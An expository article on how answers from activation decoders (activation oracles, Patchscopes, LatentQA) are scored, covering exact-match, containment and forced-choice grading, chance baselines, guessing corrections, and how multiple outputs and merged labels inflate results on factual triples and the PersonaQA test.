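# Exact-match and multiple-choice scoring of activation decoders, and their chance rates

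## How answers read from activations are graded, and what chance means

An activation decoder is a language model that takes in a second language model's internal activations and states in words what they contain. Researchers build decoders to find out what the second model does not write down, such as a rule it follows or a fact it picked up in training. Decoders also produce fluent nonsense, so their answers need checking. When researchers know the true answer, they can apply a fixed rule, either using a program to look for the right word in the output or having the decoder pick the right option from a list. The meaning of the resulting percentage depends on how strict the rule is and on what a decoder could score while ignoring the activations.

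### Activations and the models that read them

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, it computes an activation for each token, a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers that a person can't interpret by reading them. The activation contains the information the model has computed so far about the token and its context, and the next layer uses it in its own computation.

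The older tool for reading activations is the probe, a small classifier trained on labelled activations to predict one property. It can only choose among classes fixed in advance. A decoder, which some papers call a verbalizer or an activation oracle, takes a question in ordinary language and answers in ordinary language. The model whose activations it reads is called the target model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on probes and the methods that followed them.

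Getting a vector into a model that expects text takes a trick. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give the decoder a prompt with a layer number, a row of placeholder tokens (plain question marks, in practice) and a question: "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" The decoder processes this prompt normally through its second layer. There the program alters the decoder's own vectors at the placeholders. If h is the decoder's vector at one placeholder and v is an activation from the target model, the new vector is

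h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where ‖·‖ stands for a vector's length. Dividing v by its length keeps only its direction, and multiplying by ‖h‖ gives it a length that is normal for the decoder at that point. The remaining layers process the altered vectors together with the question, and the decoder writes its answer. It never sees the text that the target model read. Karvonen and colleagues add the activation because overwriting went badly: the decoder's vectors at the placeholders grew during training, by a factor of 20 with injection after the first layer and by 100,000 after the second.

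Four kinds of decoder are relevant here. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses one that needs no training. For example, it takes the activation for the last token of "United States" from some other text, substitutes it for the model's vector for "x" in the prompt "The largest city in x", and lets the model continue the prompt.

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) fine-tunes the decoder on activations paired with questions and written answers, much as developers train a model to answer questions about pictures.

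Activation oracles keep that design but train on a wider range of tasks. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples, which mix the LatentQA questions with yes/no classification and guessing the words before or after the activation. They wanted a decoder that could take any question, including ones very different from its training data.

Natural language autoencoders describe an activation without being given a question about it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe an activation and a second to rebuild the activation from the description alone. They reward the pair for a close reconstruction. The description is a few paragraphs long and may not mention the fact the grader is looking for.

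### Why evaluators plant facts

Grading an answer read from activations requires knowing the correct answer, and in general nobody knows what activations encode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make this point, and run their tests in settings where the correct answer follows from how they built the input.

When the questions are about text the target model has just read, a decoder can pass by recovering that text from the activations and answering from it, even though the researcher already has the text. This is called text inversion. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from one layer's activations, then gave the imperfect reconstruction to an ordinary language model. This method scored comparably to a LatentQA-trained decoder on most of six factual tasks.

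The decoder's own knowledge also complicates grading. The decoder is usually a copy of the target model, so both contain the fact that the United States uses the dollar. It can also make its own inferences. Anthropic's short account of activation oracles gives the example of a target model that has encoded several traits of a user without combining them into "this user is Irish". A decoder might combine them itself, and its answer would then be correct about the user but misreport what the target model had inferred.

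Evaluators therefore plant facts by fine-tuning the target model (training it a little further) on something that exists nowhere else, either the biography of an invented person, as in the PersonaQA test, or a secret word that the model is trained to hint at but never write. They then take activations from a prompt that does not contain the fact and question a decoder that was never trained on it. A right answer can come only from the activations or from luck. Karvonen and colleagues borrow the idea from auditing games, in which an investigator has to uncover what fine-tuning put into a model when ordinary questioning does not reveal it. Such narrow fine-tuning may leave traces that are unusually easy to read, so the training data for some of the secret-keeping models were 90% ordinary chat.

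Planting does not get rid of luck, and how much luck can earn depends on the grading rule.

### Five grading rules and one answer

Under **exact match**, an answer counts only if the whole output equals the reference after stated clean-up, such as lower-casing. Free-running decoders rarely output only the answer, so graders usually use a **containment match**, where the reference may appear anywhere in the output. Ghandeharioun and colleagues and Li and colleagues both check roughly the first 20 tokens, and Li and colleagues ignore case. An **alias table** lists synonyms and other spellings that also count. The one in Karvonen and colleagues' PersonaQA test covers about ten attributes and accepts "hockey" for "ice hockey" and "USA", "US" or "America" for "United States".

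In a **forced choice**, the decoder must pick its answer from a list, and the wrong options are called distractors. The decoder may name its choice, as in one test where Karvonen and colleagues tell it to answer only "Male" or "Female".

In the other form of forced choice, the decoder scores the options instead of generating an answer. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) put each option where the answer would go and add up the log probabilities that the decoder assigns to its tokens. They then rescale the results to sum to 1 across the options and take the highest-scoring option as the answer.

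Suppose the planted fact is that an invented person's favourite sport is ice hockey. The decoder answers an open question about the sport with "Probably hockey, or another winter sport." The options in the forced-choice questions are ice hockey, football, tennis and cricket.

| Rule | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The output is a sentence, not "ice hockey" | Wrong |
| Containment match | The string "ice hockey" does not occur | Wrong |
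| Containment with alias table | "hockey" is on the table | Right |
| Forced choice by naming | With the list in its prompt, the decoder writes "ice hockey" | Right |
| Forced choice by scoring | Raw probabilities of 0.04, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 become 0.50, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125 | Right |

In the last row, 92% of the decoder's probability was on strings outside the list, and rescaling discarded it. The decoder still gets full marks, even though it would hardly ever write "ice hockey" unprompted.

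A forced-choice score depends on the list of options as well as on the decoder. If the decoder had written only "some winter sport", it would have scored zero under every free-text rule. It would probably still have earned the point in both forced choices, because the list has only one winter sport. It might have lost that point if the distractors had been curling, bobsleigh and speed skating.

Any free-text answer that passes exact match also passes containment, and any that passes containment also passes when aliases are accepted. Forced choice doesn't fit into this ordering because it is a different task. A decoder could write the right word unaided and still pick the wrong one from a list.

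The errors also differ in direction, since exact match underrates the decoder and containment often overrates it. Under containment, "not ice hockey" passes, an output that lists six sports may pass, and a string search that ignores word boundaries will find "tea" in "steak". Torrielli and colleagues avoid most of these errors in free text by counting only whichever of their 20 candidate words appears first in the output. This rule requires the grader to have a list of candidates, though the decoder never sees it.

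### Four reference levels

The chance rate is the expected score of a decoder that uses no information from the activations. Any of four figures can serve as the chance rate, and they can differ widely.

The familiar chance rate is **1/k**, the expected score of a decoder that picks uniformly at random from k options. This is 0.50 for a yes/no question, 0.25 for four options and 0.05 for twenty, however the right answers are distributed.

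But a decoder that ignores the activations need not pick uniformly. Let s(w) be the share of questions whose right answer is w, and let q(w) be the probability that this decoder answers w. Its expected accuracy is the sum of s(w) · q(w) over all options. That sum is at most the largest s(w), which the decoder reaches by always giving the most frequent right answer. This maximum accuracy is the **constant-answer baseline**.

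If all options are equally frequent, the largest share is 1/k, so the two levels are equal. Torrielli and colleagues rely on this, since each of their 20 secret words is the right answer equally often. Without the injected activations, the decoder's input is the same for all 20 words, so no method could be right more than one time in twenty.

Real answer pools are rarely this even. For example, a pool of 100 invented people might have ten favourite sports, with football the favourite of 46 people and each of the other nine the favourite of 6. With ten possible answers, 1/k is 0.10. Guessing each sport in proportion to its share scores 0.46² + 9 × 0.06², or about 0.24, and always answering "football" scores 0.46. A decoder that scores 0.40 on this pool is therefore at four times 1/k but does worse than always answering "football". This matters because language models give some answers more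 often than others, and a popular sport is likely to be one of them. Balancing the pool removes the problem. Karvonen and colleagues do this for their yes/no questions by keeping the numbers of positive and negative cases roughly equal.

The ceiling also holds only if each output gives one answer per question, which containment scoring does not enforce. An output that mentions both football and tennis would score 0.52 on the same pool, and each further sport would add 0.06. The chance rate for free text scored by containment therefore can't be calculated without counting how many candidates a typical output names.

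The **text-only baseline** is the score of a language model that gets the target model's input text and the question but no activations. Li and colleagues ran it on six kinds of factual question that earlier work had used to evaluate decoders, such as a country's currency. With one 8-billion-parameter model, the LatentQA-trained decoder and the plain model given the text both averaged 0.64. With another, the decoder averaged 0.61 and the plain model 0.68. Guessing at random among the world's currencies would score close to zero, so the decoder would look very good compared with a chance rate of 1/k. The text-only scores are, if anything, too low, because the plain model tends to ramble and the grader reads only 20 tokens.

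A stricter version of this comparison also trains the text-only model. Early in their work on *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trained a model with the same objective as the decoder but gave it the preceding text instead of the activations. It performed about as well as the decoder, but they are not confident enough in the run to present it as strong evidence. They reasonably add that decoders could still be useful if the two performed equally well, since a researcher may want to know whether one particular activation contains a given piece of information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise expect that a model with the full input would do well on all five of their tests of what descriptions recover. They use those tests mainly to compare autoencoders.

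With a planted fact, the text no longer contains the answer, so the text-only baseline should score no better than blind guessing. It may still score higher, because an invented person's name can hint at a country.

The last baseline is the **decoder run without activations**, which gets the same question and placeholders but no injected activations. Since it has neither the target's text nor its activations, its score comes only from the wording of the question and the decoder's default tendencies. That score can be misleadingly low, because a decoder that always received activations in training may behave strangely when given only the question-mark placeholders and do worse than sensible guessing. A constant answer is therefore the safer baseline.

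Another option is to inject activations from an unrelated context and see whether the answer changes, which Bauer and colleagues call the swap test. Barez and colleagues describe a similar precaution for probes, called control tasks. Researchers train a probe on randomly labeled inputs and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference, called selectivity, excludes what the probe could achieve on arbitrary labels.

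Many papers also compare their decoder with an untrained copy of the same model, used as in Patchscopes. This comparison measures how much the training helps, but it doesn't give a chance rate because the untrained copy still receives the activations.

A decoder's score must beat the constant-answer baseline and the run without activations to support the claim that the decoder reads something from activations. It must also beat the text-only baseline to support the claim that the decoder reads something the text does not reveal. Beating 1/k alone establishes neither claim unless the pool is balanced.

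### The correction for guessing

Accuracies on lists of different lengths are not comparable as they stand, and the standard repair is a short piece of algebra. Suppose the decoder gets the answer from the activations for a share p of the questions and guesses blindly among k options for the rest. It is right on all of the first share and on one in k of the remainder, so its accuracy is

a = p + (1 − p)/k

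Subtracting 1/k from both sides leaves a − 1/k = p · (1 − 1/k), and therefore

p = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

This chance-adjusted score is 0 at chance, 1 for a perfect decoder, and negative for a decoder that does worse than chance.

In the table, the decoder reads the answer for one question in ten (p = 0.10), and only the number of options varies. The last column gives the standard error of the recovered p on a 250-question test, which is roughly the error to expect from sampling alone.

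| Options (k) | Chance rate (1/k) | Accuracy (a) | Standard error of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.039 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.145 | 0.023 |

The same decoder can thus have an accuracy of 0.55 with two options and 0.145 with twenty. The shorter list also measures p less precisely. A true p of 0.10 lies about one and a half standard errors from zero with two options, so a test of that size could easily miss it, but more than four standard errors from zero with twenty.

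The formula works with any baseline b in place of 1/k, but the choice of b can change the sign of the score. For the decoder that scored 0.40 on the football-heavy pool, b = 0.10 gives a chance-adjusted score of 0.33, while b = 0.46 gives −0.11. On AObench, their suite of tests for activation oracles, Bauer and colleagues report chance-adjusted scores of 0.244 for the original training recipe and 0.435 after their improvements. They give no formula, and the suite mixes yes/no items with open answers that a language model grades, so readers cannot convert 0.435 back to an accuracy.

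Chance adjustment assumes that a decoder either has the answer or guesses blindly. Decoders break this assumption when they have partial information about the answer or favor one response. A decoder that says "No" to every item of a balanced yes/no test gets a chance-adjusted score of exactly 0, even if it assigns "Yes" a higher probability on items where "Yes" is right than on items where "No" is.

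Partial information has the opposite effect. Suppose a list of 20 words holds five colours, five animals, five tools and five foods, and the activations reveal only the category. The decoder always picks from the right five words and is correct one time in five. Its chance-adjusted score is (0.20 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 0.16, the same as if it could read 16% of the answers exactly and guessed the rest. But it actually narrows the list to five words every time and can never read the exact answer. In free text the same decoder might write "a colour", which would score zero under exact match, containment or an alias table.

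## Patchscopes on factual triples: a hit in any of many outputs counts

Containment matching is already somewhat lenient, because the right word may appear anywhere in the output. Scoring is even more lenient for Patchscopes in a factual test that three research groups have used. Patchscopes produces one output for every layer of the decoder, and it is scored as correct if any of those outputs contains the right word.

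### How the test runs

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) collected the facts for *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, a study of how language models retrieve facts. The dataset has more than 10,000 facts under 47 relations, each written as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet). They scored one guess per fact, checking whether the most probable next token matched the first token of the object, and plotted the score of random guessing beside each relation.

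Li and colleagues reproduced the decoder test on six of these relations: a country's currency, the country a dish comes from, an athlete's position, an athlete's sport, the company behind a product, and the constellation a star belongs to. The main runs used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small 32-layer model from Meta, as both the target model and the decoder.

The target model reads text that mentions the subject, for example "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin". A program copies activations from one of the target model's layers (the source layer) and inserts them into the decoder, whose prompt is "The official currency of x". The decoder generates at most 20 tokens, and the program searches them for the object, ignoring case.

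The decoder trained on LatentQA receives the activations of every token in the text at its first layer and writes one answer. Patchscopes receives the activation of one token. Nobody knows in advance which decoder layer is best for inserting it, so the program tries all 32, producing 32 outputs. Patchscopes is scored as correct if any of them contains the object. For both methods, the final score is an average over source layers 1 to 15. For each question and source layer, the grader searches up to 640 tokens of output from Patchscopes and up to 20 from the trained decoder.

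Ghandeharioun and colleagues counted Patchscopes as correct if any of its many outputs contained the answer. This rule suits their question of whether an attribute can be extracted from an activation at all, but it is less suited to their comparison with a probe, which had one guess per question. They reported a significantly higher score for Patchscopes on six of twelve relations. One of the six was the phase of a substance, where Patchscopes scored 92% and the probe 74%. A substance is normally solid, liquid or gas, so a method with dozens of outputs is very likely to name the right phase, and a probe with three guesses would have been close to perfect.

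### What the extra outputs are worth

Suppose that each output contains the right word with probability p, for whatever reason, and that the L outputs are independent. One output misses with probability 1 − p, and all of them miss with probability (1 − p)^L. The probability of at least one hit is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^L

With p = 0.01 and L = 32, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − 0.99³², or about 0.275. A decoder that names the right answer by luck in one of every hundred outputs would therefore be scored correct on more than a quarter of the questions.

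| Hit rate of one output (p) | Any of 8 outputs | Any of 32 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.275 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.97 |

Real outputs are not independent, which lowers the figure. If all 32 outputs were identical, the score would stay at p. The outputs come from the same activation, prompt and weights, and inserting a vector at layer 12 is not very different from inserting it at layer 13, so a decoder that tends to output "football" at one layer will probably do so at the next. It then hits many times for an invented person whose sport is football, but those hits earn only one point, and it misses every time for a person with any other sport.

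Many of the 32 tries may also fail for the same reason. When the program inserts the activation at a late decoder layer, the earlier layers have already processed the placeholder as a plain letter "x", and the tokens that follow can still use the result. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination. In a related test, the decoder was supposed to describe Paris Hilton, but from layer 7 onward it described x as a variable. The researchers suggest that placeholder contamination also explains the low success rate of late decoder layers on the factual triples.

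The outputs still vary enough for one to match the right answer by luck. Li and colleagues tried seven wordings of the New Zealand currency question, with one Patchscopes output for each. None of the outputs mentions the New Zealand dollar, but together they mention the UAE dirham, the peso, the US dollar and the CFA franc, with two of these in a single output. If a grader accepted a match in any of the seven, the same outputs would count as correct for quite a few other countries.

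Ghandeharioun and colleagues apply a looser version of the rule to questions that need two steps, such as who runs the company that created Visual Basic Script. A hit at any combination of source layer and decoder layer counts, which allows up to 1,600 outputs per question in the 40-layer model they used. Patchscopes scored 50% on 46 questions. The model scored 36% when prompted to think step by step and 20% when answering directly, with one output per question in each case. If the outputs were independent, a hit rate of one in a thousand per output would be enough for Patchscopes to score 80%, so the grading doesn't support comparing its percentage with the other two. They present the result as a proof of concept rather than a contest, and say that it relies on knowing how they had built the questions.

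### The scores on six relations

The results for Llama are below, with the text-only baseline in the last column.

| Relation | Questions | Patchscopes (32 outputs) | Trained decoder (one output) | Text only (one output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 128 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Dish's country | 36 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's position | 1,344 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's sport | 1,088 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
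| Product's company | 864 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Star's constellation | 176 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Average | | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Patchscopes comes last on every relation despite its 32 tries. The extra tries can only raise its score, so they don't cast doubt on the ranking. The 0.38 is harder to interpret, since nobody knows how much of it comes from the extra outputs. The fine-tuning that Pan and colleagues introduced may not explain the whole 26-point gap either, because the trained decoder receives every token's activation and Patchscopes receives only one.

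The trained decoder and the text-only model tie in the published average, which gives the 36 questions about dishes the same weight as the 1,344 about positions. Weighting each relation by its number of questions gives about 0.71 for the trained decoder, 0.66 for the text-only model and 0.47 for Patchscopes. The trained decoder does better on the two athlete relations, which are the largest, and Li and colleagues mark both differences as statistically significant. Their broader point still holds, because the text-only model reaches most of the trained decoder's accuracy on all six relations without seeing any activations.

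A rerun of the same Patchscopes test casts more doubt on the 0.38. The original code had spread the runs over many processors. When Li and colleagues ran them one after another, the average rose to 0.49, and the score on athletes' sports rose from 0.73 to 0.86, above the trained decoder's score. They attribute the change to non-determinism and conclude that Patchscopes is often inconsistent, though all six scores went up.

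Random variation over several thousand questions should raise some results and lower others, so I think a systematic difference between the two versions of the code is more likely than chance.

### One source layer and one decoder layer

Li and colleagues also report Patchscopes with a single output, taking the activation from source layer 15 and inserting it at the decoder's first layer. The scores are much lower in this configuration, which they report twice with slightly different numbers.

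| Relation | Any of 32 outputs, source layers 1–15 | One output, first report | One output, second report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Dish's country | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Athlete's position | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Product's company | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Star's constellation | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

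The drop from 0.38 to roughly 0.11 can't be attributed to the 31 lost guesses alone, because the source layers change too. The higher score averages over fifteen source layers, while the lower ones use only the fifteenth, which may be a poor layer for Patchscopes to read. The decoder's first layer may also be an unusually good or bad place to insert an activation. The two single-output columns are also rough figures, since they differ by up to seven points on what seems to be the same set-up.

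The trained decoder averages 0.61 when it reads only layer 15, close to its 0.64 over all fifteen layers, so the facts are evidently still present at layer 15. This is only a partial check on the source layer, because the decoder was trained on layer 15 and Patchscopes involves no training.

Taken at face value, the single-output scores give a rough idea of how correlated the outputs are. Thirty-two independent outputs with a hit rate of 0.10 to 0.12 would score above 0.95. The actual score of 0.38 is what four or five independent outputs would achieve. A clean test would hold the source layers fixed and plot the score against the number of decoder layers counted, from one to 32, using outputs the experiment has already generated.

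### The 20-token limit

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also set the 20-token limit, to reduce computation while leaving room for fluent answers in which the key word is not the first. They used the same limit to filter the questions, keeping only facts that the model itself could state within it.

Twenty tokens is about fifteen English words. Patchscopes prompts are unfinished sentences, so the natural next word is the answer. A chat model that receives a passage and a question tends to start by restating the question or commenting on the passage, and may reach the limit before it names the currency. The grader marks that the same as naming the wrong currency, which holds down the text-only scores. On the persona questions, Li and colleagues found that most of the text-only responses from Ministral, the second model they tested, were refusals or chat that ran past the limit.

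Training on LatentQA teaches a decoder to answer briefly, and this brevity could explain part of its advantage over a chat model. But the trained decoder can still fail to reach an answer. When asked for a country, where the correct answer was Vietnam, it wrote "the battalion that conceded Pho Lai to the VPA is the" and stopped, apparently because it had reached the output length limit.

Raising the length limit would help wordy models, but it would also let every output mention more candidates, and Patchscopes would get that advantage in each of its 32 outputs. Asking the text-only model for a one-word answer is a simpler fix that doesn't loosen the matching rule.

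### Shuffled personas

The best evidence on what the extra outputs are worth comes from a test on invented people. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on biographies of 72 invented people after shuffling their attributes, so that the right sport or country could no longer be guessed from the name. The target model then read "My name is" followed by a name, and the decoder completed phrases such as "The favorite sport of x".

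Patchscopes scored 0.24 on favourite sport and 0.27 on favourite board game. The text-only model, with one output, scored 0.03 and 0.00. Both differences are statistically significant and look like evidence that Patchscopes recovered planted facts from the activations. The trained decoder, also with one output, scored 0.08 and 0.01.

Li and colleagues offer another explanation, that 32 outputs are likely to include the right answer by luck because there are few well-known sports and board games. To test this, they prompted Llama 32 times per question with different random seeds and no activations, and counted a question as right if any of the 32 answers contained the reference answer. The text-only scores rose to 0.19 on both attributes.

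| Attribute | Patchscopes, 32 outputs | Text only, 32 outputs | Text only, one output | Patchscopes, 32 outputs, activations without the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Food | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Drink | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Music genre | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Sport | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Board game | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.27 |

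The remaining gap, which they attribute to wordiness, may just be sampling noise. With one question per person, the standard error of a difference between two such scores is about 0.07, and the gaps are 0.05 and 0.08.

The last column is stronger evidence, although Li and colleagues ran that experiment for another purpose. Here Patchscopes reads activations from a model fine-tuned on the original biographies, and the grader marks its outputs against the shuffled answers. This target model never saw the shuffled facts, so its activations can't contain them. Patchscopes still scores 0.22 on sport and 0.27 on board game. With those figures as the chance rates, its chance-adjusted score with the right activations is about 0.03 for sport and zero for board game.

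In the reverse experiment, Patchscopes reads the model that learned the shuffled facts, but the grader marks its output against the original, unshuffled answers. Patchscopes scores 0.41 on sport and 0.47 on board game. The original attributes fit the names (Mohammad Aziz is from Pakistan and likes cricket), so the decoder seems to pick up the name, or a hint of it, and fill in the stereotype from its own knowledge.

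A score of 0.27 is also almost exactly what 32 independent outputs would earn if each had a one in a hundred chance of a hit. Correlated outputs would need a higher hit rate, but that is plausible for a popular board game. Favourite dishes and drinks are far more varied, and the extra outputs add almost nothing to those scores. In another version of the data, every attribute is made up, with sports like "Zephyrball", and Patchscopes running on Llama scores zero throughout because none of its 32 outputs contains the right word.

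### Making the comparison fair

The simplest fix is to score only one output per method for each fact. The evaluator would choose the decoder layer on a separate set of facts, then report the score at that layer on the rest. This ignores the possibility that different facts are readable at different layers. A majority vote over the 32 outputs would partly account for that possibility while still scoring Patchscopes on one answer per fact.

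The alternative is to give every method 32 guesses, including the trained decoder. Li and colleagues gave the text-only model 32 guesses on the shuffled personas, but not on the six factual relations. Even with equal numbers of guesses, one method may be more likely to hit the answer by luck, since a confident model may repeat the same answer 32 times while Patchscopes names nine different currencies. Evaluators should therefore report how many distinct candidates each method names per question. They should also leave out relations with very few possible answers, where any method with 32 varied guesses would score close to 100%.

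A swap test would measure the chance rate more directly than either repair. For the factual triples, this could mean inserting the activation for Japan and checking whether any of the 32 outputs contains the currency of New Zealand. The prompt, the number of outputs, the token limit and the correlations between layers would all stay the same, so the score would be the chance rate for this exact procedure. The test would double the computation, which already covers 2,880 combinations of relation, source layer and decoder layer for six relations.

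## PersonaQA: word matching, synonyms and the size of the answer pool

A decoder that writes only one answer per question gets no extra tries, but its score still depends on which words the grader accepts and how many different answers are in the pool. PersonaQA, a test about invented people, shows both effects. Li and colleagues designed it but had not released their data when Karvonen and colleagues wanted to use it, so the second group built its own version with the designers' guidance.

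### How Karvonen and colleagues run the test

Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, generated 100 fictional people. Each has a name and six attributes that suit the name: a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Ahmed Hassan, for example, comes from Egypt and likes koshari, mint tea and backgammon. A program then shuffled each attribute separately across the 100 people, so Ahmed Hassan might now come from Italy and like jollof rice, sangria and Scrabble.

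Claude also wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, with instructions to include every attribute word for word. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned the target models on these 50,000 texts, always with the person's name as the prompt. In the test, the target model reads only "My name is Ahmed Hassan". The decoder receives the activations of all those tokens and a question such as "What is this person's favorite food?" The decoder was trained on activations from the original model, before this fine-tuning.

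### What shuffling does to chance

Shuffling breaks the link between a name and its attributes but leaves each answer as common as before. If 20 of the 100 people liked football before the shuffle, 20 still do afterwards, so a decoder that always answers "football" still gets 20 right and the constant-answer baseline is unchanged. Li and colleagues recognise that a decoder could still guess from how common an attribute is, which is why they also made the version with invented names and attributes.

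The table gives the scores of the LatentQA-trained decoder with Llama as the target model. The fourth column gives a measured chance rate, because the activations come from a target model that never learned the shuffled facts. The Patchscopes test used the same control.

| Attribute | Attributes that suit the name | Shuffled | Shuffled, target never learned the facts | Made up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
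| Country | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Food | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Drink | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Music genre | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Sport | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Board game | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

When the attributes no longer suit the names, the average falls from 0.33 to about 0.04, which is also the average of the measured chance rates. So there is no sign that this decoder read any shuffled fact. The 0.33 could come entirely from stereotypes about the names, as with Patchscopes. When the decoder read the model that had learned the shuffled facts, it named the country that suited the name 94% of the time, although the model had learned a different one.

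A shuffle can also leave some of the original links in place. Karvonen and colleagues' shuffle is supposed to give everyone a new value, yet in their example Ahmed Hassan likes "Arabic pop" before the shuffle and "Arabic Pop" after it. The example may be only an illustration, but a shuffling program that compares exact strings would treat those as different genres and let two fans of Arabic pop swap values. A case-insensitive grader would then give the decoder a point for guessing the genre from the name.

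### Made-up answers and small pools

A decoder will almost never write a made-up attribute such as "Zephyrball" by chance, but made-up attributes may also make the test impossible. Li and colleagues checked whether the target model had learned the made-up facts. It could complete between 50% and 92% of them, depending on the attribute, but the decoder still scored zero. That could be because the activations for "My name is" followed by a name don't contain the facts, or because the decoder can't spell out a word it has never seen.

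In a follow-up, the decoder first learned the made-up vocabulary from facts about 160 of 200 people, with at most ten possible answers per attribute. On the other 40 people it averaged 0.24, and a linear probe trained on the target model's activations averaged 0.25. With ten answers, the chance rate is at least 0.10, and higher if some answers are more common than others, so chance could account for part of the decoder's rise from zero.

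Li and colleagues then gave the same decoder activations from a model that knew nothing about these people, and the decoder averaged 0.27. Some of its correct answers may be facts it had itself memorised, so 0.27 may be higher than the true chance rate. Even so, the 0.24 is weak evidence that the decoder was reading the target model's knowledge.

Karvonen and colleagues cite the probe's 25% as context for their own low scores, on the grounds that even a probe did not do well on a related dataset. That score came from a pool of ten possible answers, so it is not comparable to a score from a pool of dozens. Correcting for guessing with a chance rate of 0.10 lowers it to 0.17, and a less even pool would lower it further. The probe also had only 160 people to learn from, with more than 4,000 numbers per activation, so its score is a poor guide to how much information the activations contain.

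### What the word matching misses and what it lets through

Karvonen and colleagues use a case-insensitive containment match with their alias table of about ten entries. The table includes aliases for ice hockey, the United States and "Settlers of Catan", which can be shortened to "Catan" or "Settlers".

The alias table has only about ten entries. Karvonen and colleagues mention that often only three to five people share a given attribute value. If that held for every value, each attribute would have 20 to 33 different answers, or 120 to 200 across all six attributes, and the table would cover 5% to 8% of them. Many of the answers it left out would be dishes and drinks from around the world, which often have several English spellings. A decoder that wrote "koshary" for "koshari" would be marked wrong unless the table included that spelling.

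Long references cause the same problem. One label in Li and colleagues' shuffled data is "Asado (Argentine BBQ)". A decoder that answers "asado" names the right dish but is marked wrong, because its output doesn't contain the full label. Containment scoring allows extra words in the output but not in the reference, so long labels are harder to match than short ones.

Very short labels and aliases can cause the opposite error, giving credit for wrong answers. The letters "us" occur in "Russia", "Austria" and "Belarus", and also in "just" and "usually". If the program ignores word boundaries, a decoder could earn the point by calling an American persona Russian, or with almost any chatty answer. Karvonen and colleagues describe the rule only as a case-insensitive search and don't mention word boundaries, so their scores may or may not contain this error. Only four of the 100 people are American,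 so it could affect at most 4 of the 600 questions, or 0.7 percentage points.

Li and colleagues found an error of this kind when they ran Patchscopes on the made-up attributes with Ministral. The score was very slightly above zero, and when they checked the output behind it, the "correct" answer was part of a longer word.

Checking for word boundaries would prevent such errors, but it wouldn't help with an alias that is too broad. If "hockey" counts as "ice hockey", so does "field hockey", which is a different sport. If "America" counts as the United States, "South America" would also pass. A careful grader would need a list of exceptions as well as synonyms, or would need to read the accepted answers by hand. With 600 questions and a score of 14%, there would be 84 to read.

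### Merging labels raises the baseline

Even an accurate alias table changes the chance rate. Suppose the 100 people have these favourite sports: football 18, basketball 15, cricket 15, soccer 14, tennis 12, rugby 12, ice hockey 8 and hockey 6. The evaluator counts football and soccer as one sport, and hockey and ice hockey as another.

Now take a decoder that gets the answer from the activations for 10% of the people and says "football" for everyone else.

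| | Separate labels | Merged labels |
|---|---|---|
| Different answers | 8 | 6 |
| Chance rate (1/k) | 0.125 | 0.167 |
| Always answering "football" | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| The decoder's accuracy | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Chance-adjusted score, using the "football" baseline in the same column | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Merging the labels raises accuracy by 13 points, although the decoder reads the same share of answers as before. Accuracy with merged labels is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.32 = 0.388. Correcting for the merged baseline of 0.32 gives (0.388 − 0.32)/0.68 = 0.10, which is the share the decoder reads. An evaluator who kept the old baseline of 0.18 would compute (0.388 − 0.18)/0.82 ≈ 0.25 and conclude that the decoder reads a quarter of the answers.

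Evaluators should still merge labels that mean the same thing, because otherwise the grader marks correct answers wrong. But they have to merge the labels before counting how often the most common answer occurs.

### The open-ended scores

On the open questions, Karvonen and colleagues report about 5% accuracy for the untrained decoder and about 14% for activation oracles trained on the full data. These figures are for open-weight models. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5, a closed Anthropic model, reached 35%.

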